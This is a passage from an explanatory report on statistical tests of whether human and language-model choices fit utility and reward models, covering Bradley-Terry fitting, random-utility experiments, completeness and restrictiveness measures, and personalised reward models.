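| Every pair of 130 chatbots | 130 | 8,385 | 1 | 8,256 |

With only two responses per prompt, the comparisons form no loops, as with the separate pairs of films. If each response has its own score, some set of scores will therefore fit whatever the choice probabilities are, even if a million evaluators judge every pair.

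Four responses per prompt give three restrictions if the evaluator makes the six comparisons separately. If the evaluator instead ranks all four responses at once and the developer splits the ranking into six comparisons, those comparisons cannot form a circle. A developer who treats them as six independent answers will overestimate how consistent the evaluator is.

### Responses compared only once

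Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley–Terry model in AI. One is ranking chatbots in the chatbot arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Its organizers ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. That is enough data to estimate the 130 scores well and, if the comparisons cover enough pairs, to test whether such scores exist.

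The other use is reward modelling, where the developer typically has N responses but only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in a single pair. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Sun and colleagues explain that developers avoid this problem by computing each score from features of the prompt and response. A neural network converts each response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the same function turns every embedding into a score.

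This shared function can make the model testable even without loops. Suppose two prompts each have a pair of responses that differ only in that one is 100 words shorter. If the reward is linear in the features, evaluators should choose the shorter response equally often for both prompts. A preference for short recipes but long essays would contradict the model. In general, a linear reward with d features places at least m − d restrictions on the log-odds of m comparisons. With 4,096 features and 50,000 comparisons, that is at least 45,904 restrictions.

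However, these restrictions come from the network and its features, not from the hypothesis that people have stable preferences. A developer who discovers the difference between recipes and essays can add a feature for it and fit the new model to the same comparisons. One network's failure is therefore weak evidence that no reward function exists, and another's success may show only that it is flexible enough to fit the comparisons.

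Repeated labels are the other source of testable content. If only one evaluator judges each pair, the developer cannot tell whether 55% or 95% of evaluators would agree with that choice. If 100 evaluators judge each pair, and 80 prefer the shorter recipe but only 30 prefer the shorter essay, the developer can reject the claim that the two preferences are equally common. When evaluators split evenly on a pair, asking the same people again shows whether they hold firm but opposing preferences or are all guessing.

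Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. But their theorem assumes that a true reward exists and is a smooth function of the embedding, so it supports fitting the model but does not test it. They also argue that a developer who only wants to pick the best response needs scores that rank the responses correctly, not the exact Bradley–Terry probabilities. For that purpose, a violation of the loop condition matters only if it changes the ranking.

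### Scores that comparisons leave open

Comparisons within a group of responses never determine the overall level of their scores. If responses are compared only with others to the same prompt, the developer can add 100 to every score for one prompt without changing any predicted choice.

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two prompts. The better response to the first prompt scores 101 and the worse one 100, while the responses to the second score 1 and 0. The scores rank each pair correctly, but a developer who compared scores across prompts would conclude that the worse response to the first prompt is far better than the better response to the second. A developer who kept only responses scoring above 50 would keep a rejected response and discard a preferred one.

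Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by training the model to make the two scores in each pair average zero, which would turn both pairs in the example into 0.5 and −0.5. The zero average is a convention, because the comparisons don't show that the two pairs are equally good on average. One prompt might have two excellent responses and the other two terrible ones.

A neural network gives every response a definite score because it applies the same function to all prompts. The relative levels for different prompts depend on the network's design and training. The usual accuracy measure cannot detect an error in these levels because it only compares responses to the same prompt. Evaluators can supply the missing information by comparing responses to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues recommend for other reasons. If two prompts have two responses each, comparing all four responses links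 the two pairs and adds three restrictions.

### Fitting scores to someone who has none

A developer can fit Bradley–Terry scores even when the model is false. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with enough data, the standard fitting method then finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities describes another, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

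The fitted scores can therefore depend on which questions the developer asks. Suppose Bob chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 75% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives A, B and C equal scores. If the developer never asks Bob to compare A and C, the fitted ranking is A, B, C, and the model predicts that he will choose A over C 90% of the time, when he actually does so 25% of the time. If the developer instead leaves out the comparison of A and B, the ranking is B, C, A. If the data include one comparison of A and C for every ten of each other pair, the model still ranks A first and predicts that Bob will choose it over C 83% of the time.

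More data of the same kind would make these scores more precise without making them less misleading. Pukdee and colleagues showed this with two sets of simulated comparisons of 16 items. One set followed the Bradley–Terry model, and they altered the other to violate the model without changing the best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to those best-fitting scores in both sets, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the model was true and 6.6 points when it was false. A developer who saw only that the scores had stabilized could not have told whether the model was true.

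The Bradley–Terry model can also hold for data that contain no human preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it holds whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. For example, if a developer labeled every answer from a strong chatbot as preferred and every answer from a weak one as rejected, the model would hold exactly, with a score that measures how much more often a response comes from the strong chatbot than from the weak one. The model may fail if somebody writes each preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then not independent.

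Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on comparisons from one of the four. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 82%, depending partly on whether the training comparisons covered the kinds of difference that mattered in the test. However, the test labels came from another reward model's scores, so the experiment could not have revealed cases where human preferences don't follow a score.

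### One set of scores for many people

Even when each evaluator has a consistent ranking, their combined answers can violate the loop condition. Suppose a third of evaluators rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The log-odds are 0.69 each, and they sum to 2.08 instead of zero. Rejecting the Bradley–Terry model on pooled data is therefore not evidence that any individual lacks a preference.

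Passing the test does not show that people agree, either. If half of the evaluators rank the options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everybody tossed a coin. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when evaluators differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences behind them, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. A developer who records which evaluator gave which answers has more information, because the answers of each evaluator in this example would be consistent with one another.

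Language models can also behave as though they contained several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. They tested *strong stochastic transitivity*, a weaker condition than Bradley–Terry. It requires that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C with a frequency at least as high as the larger of those two. The condition holds whenever choices come from fixed scores plus independent noise from the same distribution, so a violation counts against Thurstone's model too.

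Chawla and colleagues rejected a single noisy ranking as an explanation for the choices in nearly all cases, and varying the wording or the order of the options did not explain the result. In a task about whom a runaway car should hit, one language model usually chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several rankings, each with Bradley–Terry noise, often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The researchers could estimate the mixture from pairwise choices only because they assumed a specific form for the noise. In simulations, their method worked well for up to four rankings but less well for five, and the estimated number of rankings was between four and five for a few of the language models.

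### How many answers a test needs

In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) found how small a violation of the Bradley–Terry model a test can reliably detect when each pair of n options gets k answers. The size of the violation, ε, is roughly the typical difference between the real probabilities and those of the closest Bradley–Terry model. The smallest detectable ε is proportional to 1/√(nk), so doubling the number of answers per pair reduces it by 29%. No test can improve on this rate in the worst case.

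Their test needs at least two answers per pair. It estimates the squared difference between the model's prediction and the real probability p of choosing a given option, which requires an estimate of p². Two independent answers both favour that option with probability p², so p² can be estimated from how often this happens. A single answer can be used to estimate p but not p², so reward data with one label per pair would not suit this test, even if the pairs formed loops.

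The total number of answers needed grows like n/ε², so testing ten options for a violation of 0.05 takes on the order of 4,000 answers, up to a constant that the theory does not specify. The observer need not ask about every pair. About n log n randomly selected pairs are enough, again up to a constant, but the test then applies only to those pairs. Makur and Singh note that no data can show whether a pair that nobody compared would have fitted the model.

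They also show that a violation on the order of 1/√n can make the Bradley–Terry ranking differ from a ranking by each option's average share of wins. With few answers per pair, a violation that a test can barely detect may therefore change which option ranks first.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extended the approach to other kinds of noise, including Thurstone's. Distinguishing one kind from another can be much harder than detecting a circle. If Bob chooses A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that he will choose A over C 88% of the time, while Thurstone's predicts 89%. Telling the two models apart would take roughly 10,000 choices between A and C, even if the observer knew the other two probabilities exactly.

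A simpler method is to simulate answers from the fitted scores and compare them with the real ones. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models' choices between films. It compares how often the choices among three films form a circle with how often they would under coin tosses and under the fitted Bradley–Terry model.

### Menus with more than two options

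When menus can have any number of options, Boltzmann choice implies the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which requires that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing x and y not depend on the menu's other options. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus. If the city adds an identical red bus, the commuter will probably still drive half of the time and split the other half between the buses. Under IIA, driving and taking the blue bus must remain equally likely. The two buses are also equally likely because they are identical, so the commuter would drive only a third of the time.

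The observer could test this prediction by asking about two menus, but testing IIA in general requires considering every menu. For ten options, IIA places 4,088 independent restrictions on the choices from all 1,013 menus. A person could violate any of these restrictions while satisfying nearly all the others.

*Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that the number of answers any general test needs grows exponentially with the number of options in the worst case. Ignoring slower-changing factors, the lower bound doubles with every two options added, so going from 10 options to 30 multiplies it by about a thousand.

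The proof starts with a person who chooses uniformly at random from every menu, which satisfies IIA. Seshadri and Ugander then raise some options' probabilities on some menus and lower them on others, so that no option becomes more or less popular overall. These changes follow many loops that connect options and menus, and each loop can run in either direction, so there are a very large number of possible violations. An observer who does not know which violation to look for cannot distinguish it from uniform choice until the same combinations of menu and option have come up often enough.

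The bound is much lower if the observer cares only about particular menus. If the menus are all the pairs of n options, the bound is proportional to n/δ², where δ is the size of the violation, which matches the rate of Makur and Singh's test. If the menus form no loops, any probabilities satisfy IIA, so a test is pointless.

Duncan Luce, who introduced the condition in this form in 1959, estimated that even the simplest test, comparing one ratio on a menu of two and a menu of three, would take thousands of answers. Economists later developed tests that need less data, but simulations by Simon Cheng and J. Scott Long showed that these often reject IIA when it is true, even with very large samples.

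### Asking a machine 17 million questions

Economists also test a weaker hypothesis called *random utility*. It allows any mixture of strict rankings, which may belong to different people or to one person whose ranking changes from one occasion to the next. The commuter with the two buses and the group of evaluators whose majorities form a circle both satisfy random utility.

Random utility still rules out some choice probabilities. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. The evaluators' probabilities add up to exactly 2, which is within the limit. Bob's are 75% each and add up to 2.25, so no mixture of rankings can produce them.

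A similar limit applies to purchases. On Bob's two original budgets, a shopper violates GARP by buying fewer than 3⅓ units of the cheaper good both times. Kitamura and Stoye (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, consider a separate group of shoppers on each budget, so each shopper is observed only once. On these budgets, random utility requires the shares of such purchases in the two groups to add up to at most 1. If everyone chose at random, the shares would add up to two thirds, so the population would pass. When Kitamura and Stoye tested British household spending on five goods, the estimated probabilities did not fit any mixture of consistent shoppers, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

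In November 2026, Chang, Saito and Zhu applied a test of this kind to two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*. Each model chose from 8,807 menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches. The menus included every pair, every set of three, and 3% of the menus of each larger size. The researchers asked about each menu 2,000 times, in random order, for a total of 17.6 million questions per model. They rejected random utility for both models. DeepSeek V4 Flash came closer to satisfying it than GPT-6 Luna, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

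With so many answers, the test can detect even small departures, and the rejection applies only to this kind of question. It is still a stronger finding than rejecting the Bradley–Terry model, because no mixture of rankings can explain the choices. The models must have responded to something about the menus themselves.

Running this experiment on one person would take more than eight years at five seconds per question and eight hours a day, and the person's tastes would probably change before the end. Chang and colleagues also analysed a pilot experiment with people, which had 25 options but only 301 menus, and could not reject random utility. A smaller experiment is less likely to detect a violation, so this result does not show that people are more consistent than language models. When they repeated the test on random subsets of 13 options, the evidence against random utility was usually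 weaker still.

Pooling many people's answers provides more data, but it changes the hypothesis being tested. If the pooled choices satisfy random utility, some population with stable rankings could have produced them. The choices of a population that chose uniformly at random from every menu would also satisfy random utility, because an equal mixture of all possible rankings gives the same probabilities.

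## Testing one inferred utility function by its predictions

A population that chooses at random satisfies random utility, but nobody can do better than guess its next choice. An observer can therefore ask both whether any utility function fits Bob's choices and whether a particular one predicts his next choice. The result can be evidence for or against that function even when no choices could refute the model it came from.

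Bob chooses one film from each of a hundred pairs, and no film appears in more than one pair, so some ranking will fit his choices whatever they are. An observer picks one utility function that fits them and uses it to predict his choices from ten new pairs. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten predictions. If Bob matches them all, the function has almost certainly captured some real pattern in his choices.

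The observer has to pick the function before seeing the ten answers. If the answers were coin tosses and the observer tried 1,000 unrelated functions afterwards, there would be a 62% chance that at least one matched all ten.

If Bob makes a choice that contradicts a prediction, the choice refutes the inferred utility function but not the model, because another ranking in the model fits all his choices so far and the observer can switch to it. If Bob's choices contradict every ranking in the model, either his preference lies outside the model or he has no stable preference.

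### Which choices the data settle

The *set of consistent preferences* contains every preference in the model that rationalizes the choices seen so far. If they all predict the same answer to a new question, the data determine the answer, provided the model is true. If they disagree, the prediction depends on how the observer picks among them.

Suppose Bob has chosen film A over B and B over C, but has not been asked about a fourth film, D. Four strict rankings are consistent with his choices, one for each place D could go.

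| New question | Consistent rankings that predict the first option | What decides the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or C | 4 of 4 | The data |
| A or D | 3 of 4 | A prior |
| B or D | 2 of 4 | A prior |
| C or D | 1 of 4 | A prior |

An observer who gives the four rankings equal weight will give Bob a 75% chance of choosing A over D. That figure depends on the equal weights. If D were a film that almost everybody loves, a sensible observer would predict that Bob would choose D.

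Many learning systems are instead biased towards simple functions. Suppose A lasts 90 minutes, B 100, C 120 and D 85. "Shorter is better" and "closer to 90 minutes is better" both fit Bob's two choices, but the first predicts that he will choose D over A, and the second predicts the reverse. The first rule is slightly simpler because it contains no number, so a system with this bias would predict D. If Bob then chooses A, his choice refutes the first rule, but the second rule and the model of all rankings still fit.

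A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models. Given the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The original language models' probabilities for such words differed in the same way. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference was surprisingly durable, apparently because the comparisons did not determine which of these words should score higher.

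### Recovering a preference with enough questions

With enough suitable questions, the choice among consistent preferences eventually stops mattering. As mentioned earlier, Chambers and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the fitted preferences approach Bob's true one as Alice adds questions. This happens whichever consistent preference she picks at each stage. Apart from a technical condition on the options, the proof needs three things:

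- Every preference in the model is continuous and *locally strict*, the condition described earlier that rules out broad regions of indifference.
- The model is *closed*, meaning that if a sequence of its members approaches some preference, that preference is also in the model.
- The questions are *exhaustive*. The options that Alice offers come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and she eventually asks about every pair of options she uses.

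Any two different preferences that meet the first condition disagree on at least one question in an exhaustive list, so Bob's answers will eventually contradict a wrong preference.

Recovery can fail without the second condition. Suppose Bob prefers more juice to less, and Alice offers him amounts up to a litre but never exactly zero. She could fit a utility function that is as high at zero as at a full litre, falls steeply to its lowest point at a tiny amount, and then rises. This function fits all his choices as long as its lowest point is at a smaller amount than any she has offered. When she offers smaller amounts, she can move the lowest point closer to zero, so she may never learn that Bob prefers some juice to none. In general, if the model contains all locally strict preferences, the fitted preferences can even approach total indifference. Assuming that more of every good is better,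 together with a weak form of transitivity, makes the model closed and prevents these failures.

Chambers and colleagues also prove a version for people who make mistakes. Alice picks the preference that disagrees with the fewest of Bob's answers. If she draws the questions at random from the whole range of options, and almost never draws a pair he is indifferent between, her estimate approaches his true preference as she asks more questions. She doesn't need to know how often he makes mistakes, only that more than half of the time he chooses the option he prefers.

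The sample sizes they guarantee to be sufficient can be enormous. For expected utility over lotteries with three prizes, halving the permitted error in the utility numbers multiplies the bound on the number of questions by 65,536, even if Bob's error rate stays well below one half. This is only an upper bound, so Bob may need to answer far fewer questions.

Recovering a preference does not automatically recover a utility function. If U represents Bob's preference, so do U/2, U/3 and so on, but these functions approach zero everywhere, and a function that is zero everywhere represents indifference. *Recovering utility* shows that assuming more money is better is enough to recover the standard kinds of utility function for choices between uncertain payments of money, along with the person's beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

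### Why fast learning leaves nothing to test

An exhaustive list includes many questions whose answers Alice could already predict. A system designed to learn quickly would skip them, as the search for the value of Bob's time did. That search could never find a contradiction, and neither can any other system that skips such questions, as long as Bob makes no mistakes.

Without noise, a question can either narrow the set of preferences consistent with Bob's choices or refute the model, but not both. When those preferences disagree about the question, at least one of them remains whichever answer Bob gives. When they all agree, the expected answer leaves the set unchanged, and the other answer rules out every preference in it.

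A system can infer Bob's complete ranking of five options from his answers to at most seven questions, each asking him to choose between two options. Suppose he chooses A over B, C over D, and then A over C. These choices establish the order A, C, D and place B somewhere below A. Two more questions place E in that order, the first comparing it with C. At most two further questions then place B among the options below A. Any pattern of answers to these questions would have produced a complete ranking.

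Five options form ten pairs, so at least three pairs are left over once the ranking is found. The ranking predicts the choice in each of these pairs, and asking about them tests it. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would match three predictions one time in eight. Occasionally six questions are enough to find the ranking, which leaves four for the test. Including those cases, the coin-tosser passes 11.7% of the time, the same as when the observer asks all ten questions in any order.

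With more options, a good test takes up a smaller share of the questions. Ten options form 45 pairs, and a system can rank the options with at most 22 comparisons. If someone chose by coin toss, testing the ranking on seven of the remaining pairs, picked at random, would reveal at least one wrong prediction more than 99% of the time.

However, the leftover pairs are the easy ones. The system must have asked about every pair of neighbours in the ranking, because their order can't be inferred from other answers. The leftover pairs are therefore at least two places apart, so someone who is inconsistent only about close decisions might pass every time. To detect this, the observer has to repeat some of the questions about neighbours.

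### When answers are noisy

If Bob sometimes makes mistakes, a single unexpected answer makes some preferences less probable without ruling them all out. Asking him to choose between A and B again can then help both to fit the model and to test it. His answer improves the estimate of how reliably he prefers A, and may also show that he is less reliable than the model assumed.

But fast learning and testing still favour different questions. A system designed to learn quickly usually asks questions to which either answer seems about equally likely, so neither answer is strong evidence against its fitted scores. Confident predictions provide a better test. Suppose the scores give Bob a 95% chance of choosing as predicted on each of ten new questions, and he goes against four of the predictions. If the scores were right, this would happen only about once in 1,000 times. The observer should then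 refit the model to all the answers. If other scores explain them well, only the original scores were wrong, but if no scores do, the model itself is in doubt.

Noise also makes it more important to have *held-out choices*, which the observer uses only to check predictions. A flexible function can fit Bob's mistakes along with his preferences, which improves its fit to the old answers but not its predictions of new ones.

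The share of held-out choices that a function predicts correctly is hard to interpret without knowing how often the person chooses what they prefer. If Bob picks his preferred option 80% of the time, even someone who knew his preferences perfectly would predict only 80% of his choices correctly. A function that is right 75% of the time is then close to the best possible. If Bob always picked his preferred option, 75% would be much less impressive.

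### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turn this comparison into a measure. A model's *completeness* is

(E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best),

where each E is an expected prediction error. E_naive comes from a simple baseline such as guessing, E_model from the best-fitting member of the model, and E_best from the best possible predictor with the same information. In the example above, the errors are 50%, 25% and 20%, so the completeness is 25/30, or 83%.

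Their main example is an experiment in which 179 students in Zurich valued 50 gambles. For each gamble, a student reported a *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount they considered as good as the gamble. The baseline prediction was the gamble's average payoff. The researchers approximated the best possible predictor with the average answer that other students gave to the same gamble. They divided the answers into ten parts, fitted each model to nine and predicted the tenth, then repeated this until they had held out every part once.

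| Predictor | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer to the same gamble | 65.58 | 100% |

Cumulative prospect theory allows for people distorting probabilities and treating gains and losses differently. Almost none of its error, though it looks large, could have been avoided with a single prediction per gamble for all students. This comparison treated differences between the students as unpredictable. An observer who also used each student's other answers might predict better, which would make prospect theory less complete by comparison. A score of 95% for a group is therefore not evidence that the theory captures 95% of what one could learn about any member of it.

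The score also depends on the questions, so somebody who selected them could make the same model look mediocre or nearly perfect. The researchers tested a model of how people play unfamiliar games. The model assumes that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. It was 68% complete for games in which no action was always worse than another, and 97% complete for games in which one action was clearly best against a random opponent.

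### Restrictiveness

Prospect theory might be 95% complete because it describes people well, or because it can imitate almost any set of answers. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, distinguished these explanations by fitting the theory to artificial data. They generated random certainty equivalents, requiring only that each lie between the gamble's two prizes and that a better gamble never have a lower value than a worse one. For each artificial data set, they divided the error of the theory's best fit by the baseline's error. The average of these ratios is the theory's *restrictiveness*. It is 0 if the theory fits all the artificial data perfectly, and 1 if it fits no better than the baseline.

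Even on invented answers, prospect theory scored 0.29, meaning it removed 71% of the baseline's error. The table compares versions of the theory with different free parameters on the gambles that involved gains.

| What the fit can adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money, and shape and level of probability distortion | 95% | 0.29 |
| Shape and level of probability distortion | 91% | 0.49 |
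| Value of money, and shape of probability distortion | 84% | 0.43 |
| Value of money only (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |

Fixing the value of money lowers completeness by four points and makes the theory much more restrictive. The version in the second row also does better than the one in the third on both measures, a difference that counting parameters would not have revealed because each has two free parameters.

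Selten's measure of predictive success, described earlier, counts only exact fits. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, points out that it therefore assigns maximum restrictiveness to any theory of this type. Three parameters can exactly reproduce only a vanishingly small share of all possible lists of 25 valuations, though they may come close to many more. For choices between pairs of options, Balduzzi's falsifiability score is already a restrictiveness measure of the newer kind, with random guessing as the baseline and coin tosses as the artificial data.

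As with power, the result depends on what the observer counts as random. Prospect theory scored from 0.17 to 0.41 when the researchers made modest changes to how they generated the artificial valuations. The result also depends on the questions, since the theory scored 0.50 on gambles with three prizes.

Researchers can measure restrictiveness even when they cannot list the functions that a system might produce. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, gave the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 a sample of certainty equivalents and asked it to write a program that predicts others. In the first setup, it reasoned minimally and could not run code, while in the second it reasoned at length and could run code for up to 20 rounds. On the students' real answers, completeness was 0.988 in the first setup and 0.989 in the second. On artificial data with 100 examples, restrictiveness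 was 0.328 in the first and 0.025 in the second.

The programs show where the difference came from. On the artificial data, 92% of the time the first setup used a standard economic formula with one utility function and one rule for distorting probabilities. The second did so only 10% of the time and otherwise mostly fitted more flexible formulas. On the real data, both used the standard formula every time. A good fit from the second setup is therefore weaker evidence that the data have any particular structure, although held-out predictions alone could not have distinguished the two setups.

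A high restrictiveness score can also mean that a system is bad at learning from examples. When the first setup could reason at length, its restrictiveness fell to 0.087, while its completeness stayed at 0.988. The experiment is public, so the real answers may also be in the language models' training data.

Another problem, Einsiedler argues, is that both measures score a theory using the parameter values that best fit the data. Holding out some choices doesn't change this, because the observer still uses the others to pick the values. She instead drew the parameters at random from a distribution based on earlier published estimates, and scored the resulting predictions without any fitting. On average, they were 66% as complete as those of fitted prospect theory and 85% as complete as those of fitted expected utility. For disappointment aversion, another theory of choice under risk, the figure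 was only 3%, so nearly all of its success came from fitting.

The same comparison is useful for one person. Suppose a system correctly predicts 70% of Bob's choices before seeing any of them, and 75% after seeing thirteen. By then it does 25 points better than guessing, but 20 of those points come from its starting assumptions.

### What held-out choices cannot test

Held-out choices usually come from the same source as the choices used for fitting. If Bob's streaming service only offers films of at least 90 minutes, "shorter is better" and "closer to 90 minutes is better" make the same predictions on every held-out choice. The two rules can disagree only when Bob has the option of a film under 90 minutes.

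Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, measured how much such changes can matter. They fitted models to the certainty equivalents of some groups and predicted those of others. Within a group, flexible machine-learning methods usually predicted held-out answers slightly better than economic models did, so an ordinary held-out test would have favoured them. To compare predictions for new groups, they divided each method's error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the new group directly. In 90% of cases, this ratio was between 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, and between 1.02 and 6.42 for random forests, a flexible method. When all the groups had valued the same gambles, the methods did about equally well, so the flexible methods had trouble with new questions rather than new people.

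Reward models can have the same problem. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were similarly accurate on data like their training data. They disagreed on other kinds of data, especially if they had started from separately trained language models. The disagreement tended to grow as developers trained a chatbot to earn high scores from one reward model, because the chatbot became tuned to that particular model.

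An observer can look for questions on which a model might fail. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a study that trained an algorithm to predict where a simple model of game play would go wrong. The researchers used the algorithm to design new games and had people play them. The model had predicted play in existing experiments very well but did poorly on the new games. Another algorithm searched for choices between gambles that would contradict expected utility. It rediscovered several known problems and found new ones, which experiments with people confirmed. Such a search can expose weaknesses that random questions would miss, but a model may still have weaknesses that the search doesn't find.

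New questions can distinguish two explanations of a person's choices only if the explanations predict different choices in some situation. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes image-recognition systems that give similar answers but rely on different visual features. Suitable images could distinguish these systems. But no choices, held out or not, can distinguish explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation, such as the pairs of planner and reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann constructed.

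## Claims that a person's values can be learned from a few choices

An AI system that had to watch Bob for years before it could help him would be of little use, so developers want it to learn from a handful of choices. Researchers published many such systems in 2025 and 2026. The usual evidence for them is that they predict a user's later choices, and the usual conclusion is that they have learned what the user wants. That conclusion rests on three premises:

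- After a few choices, the system predicts the person's later choices well.
- It does so because of what those few choices revealed about the person.
- A system that can predict a person's choices knows the person's values.

A system might predict Bob's choices well from what most people like, without having learned anything about Bob. Even if it had learned all of his habits, it might still be unable to identify which of them he would like to give up.

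### What thirteen choices added

The 267 subjects in Ellis and Huang's experiment made the lottery choices that Claude learned from, and also wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Their bonus could depend on what the agent chose, so they had a reason to write the instructions carefully. The table shows how well different kinds of information about each subject predicted their 13 later choices.

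| Information about the subject | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Two choices on harder questions | about 71% |
| Claude's own description of the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, with an expected utility model instead of Claude | 75% |

Claude's predictions were therefore as accurate with two well-chosen choices as with a written prompt. But with no information about the subject, Claude scored 15 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Two choices added about 6 points and the other eleven about 3, so most of its accuracy above chance came from general assumptions about people.

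The questions also varied a lot in difficulty. In the easy ones, one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher average payoff, and Claude predicted 99% of these choices from the full data. It predicted about 70% of the rest. The new pairs closely resembled the old ones, with slightly different numbers or prizes ten times as large, so the experiment did not test whether the predictions would hold for choices about insurance or pensions.

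The last row of the table is for a textbook formula that uses one number for the subject's attitude to risk and allows for random error. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from Claude's.

### One person's thirteen held-out choices

Suppose Bob was one of the subjects, and somebody claims that two of his choices raised the accuracy of predictions about him from 65% to 71%. To test this on Bob alone, with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the number of held-out choices needed is about

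[(1.645 × √(0.65 × 0.35) + 0.842 × √(0.71 × 0.29)) / 0.06]² ≈ 380.

Bob made 13. The same formula gives the numbers for other comparisons.

| Accuracy claimed | Accuracy to rule out | Held-out choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 50% (coin tosses) | 25 |
| 74% | 65% (no information) | 165 |
| 71% | 65% (no information) | 380 |
| 74% | 71% (written instructions) | 1,400 |

With 13 held-out choices, the system would have to get at least 12 right before an observer could reject a true accuracy of 65% at the 5% level. A system with a true accuracy of 71% would get that many right 7% of the time, and one with 74% would 11% of the time.

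Together, the subjects made 3,471 held-out choices, more than enough to detect an average gain of a few points. The pooled data therefore test the method across people, but not the preferences it inferred for any one of them.

Ellis and Huang report that the 13 choices predicted better than the written instructions for 46% of subjects, worse for 28% and equally well for 27%. However, the two sets of predictions differed on only a quarter of the questions, so each person's result depended on about three questions. Even if the choices had exactly the same three-point advantage for everybody, chance alone would produce similar differences between subjects, with a split of roughly 47%, 31% and 22%.

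Ellis and Huang also asked subjects which source the agent should use. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that predicted better, which was not significantly more than half. But always picking the choice data would have been right only 62% of the time, so this is weak evidence that people misjudge how best to communicate with an AI. There is better evidence that some people are harder to predict than others, since a subject's match rate was three to four points lower for each additional reversal that contradicts expected utility.

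Economists have the same difficulty when they try to identify which theory of risk describes a particular person. *The statistical power of individual-level risk preference estimation* (Monroe, 2025) uses simulations to measure the statistical power of two sets of lottery questions designed for this purpose. *The Welfare Consequences of Individual-level Risk Preference Estimation* (Monroe, 2023) discusses the lack of power to tell whether a person follows expected utility theory or a rival theory in which people distort probabilities. An adviser who picks the wrong theory may misjudge which gambles would make that person better off.

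### Learning a few numbers instead of thousands

Developers of personalized reward models learn most of the model from other people, so that a new user's choices have to determine only a few numbers. As Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, one such method, called LoRe, gives option x the reward

w₁(v₁·φ(x)) + … + w_K(v_K·φ(x)).

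Here v₁ to v_K are shared lists of weights on the option's features φ(x). The developer learns these lists from everybody's choices. Only the numbers w₁ to w_K are specific to a new user, and they set how much of each shared reward to mix in. In LoRe, these numbers cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

The number of shared rewards, K, can be very small. Xu and colleagues used two in three of their four benchmarks, which leaves one number to learn about each new user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes a similar method, and *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) reproduces it with two shared rewards and one small adjustment of the mix for each user. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) instead fits 20 weights per user, each for a feature that a language model can score, such as how humorous an answer is.

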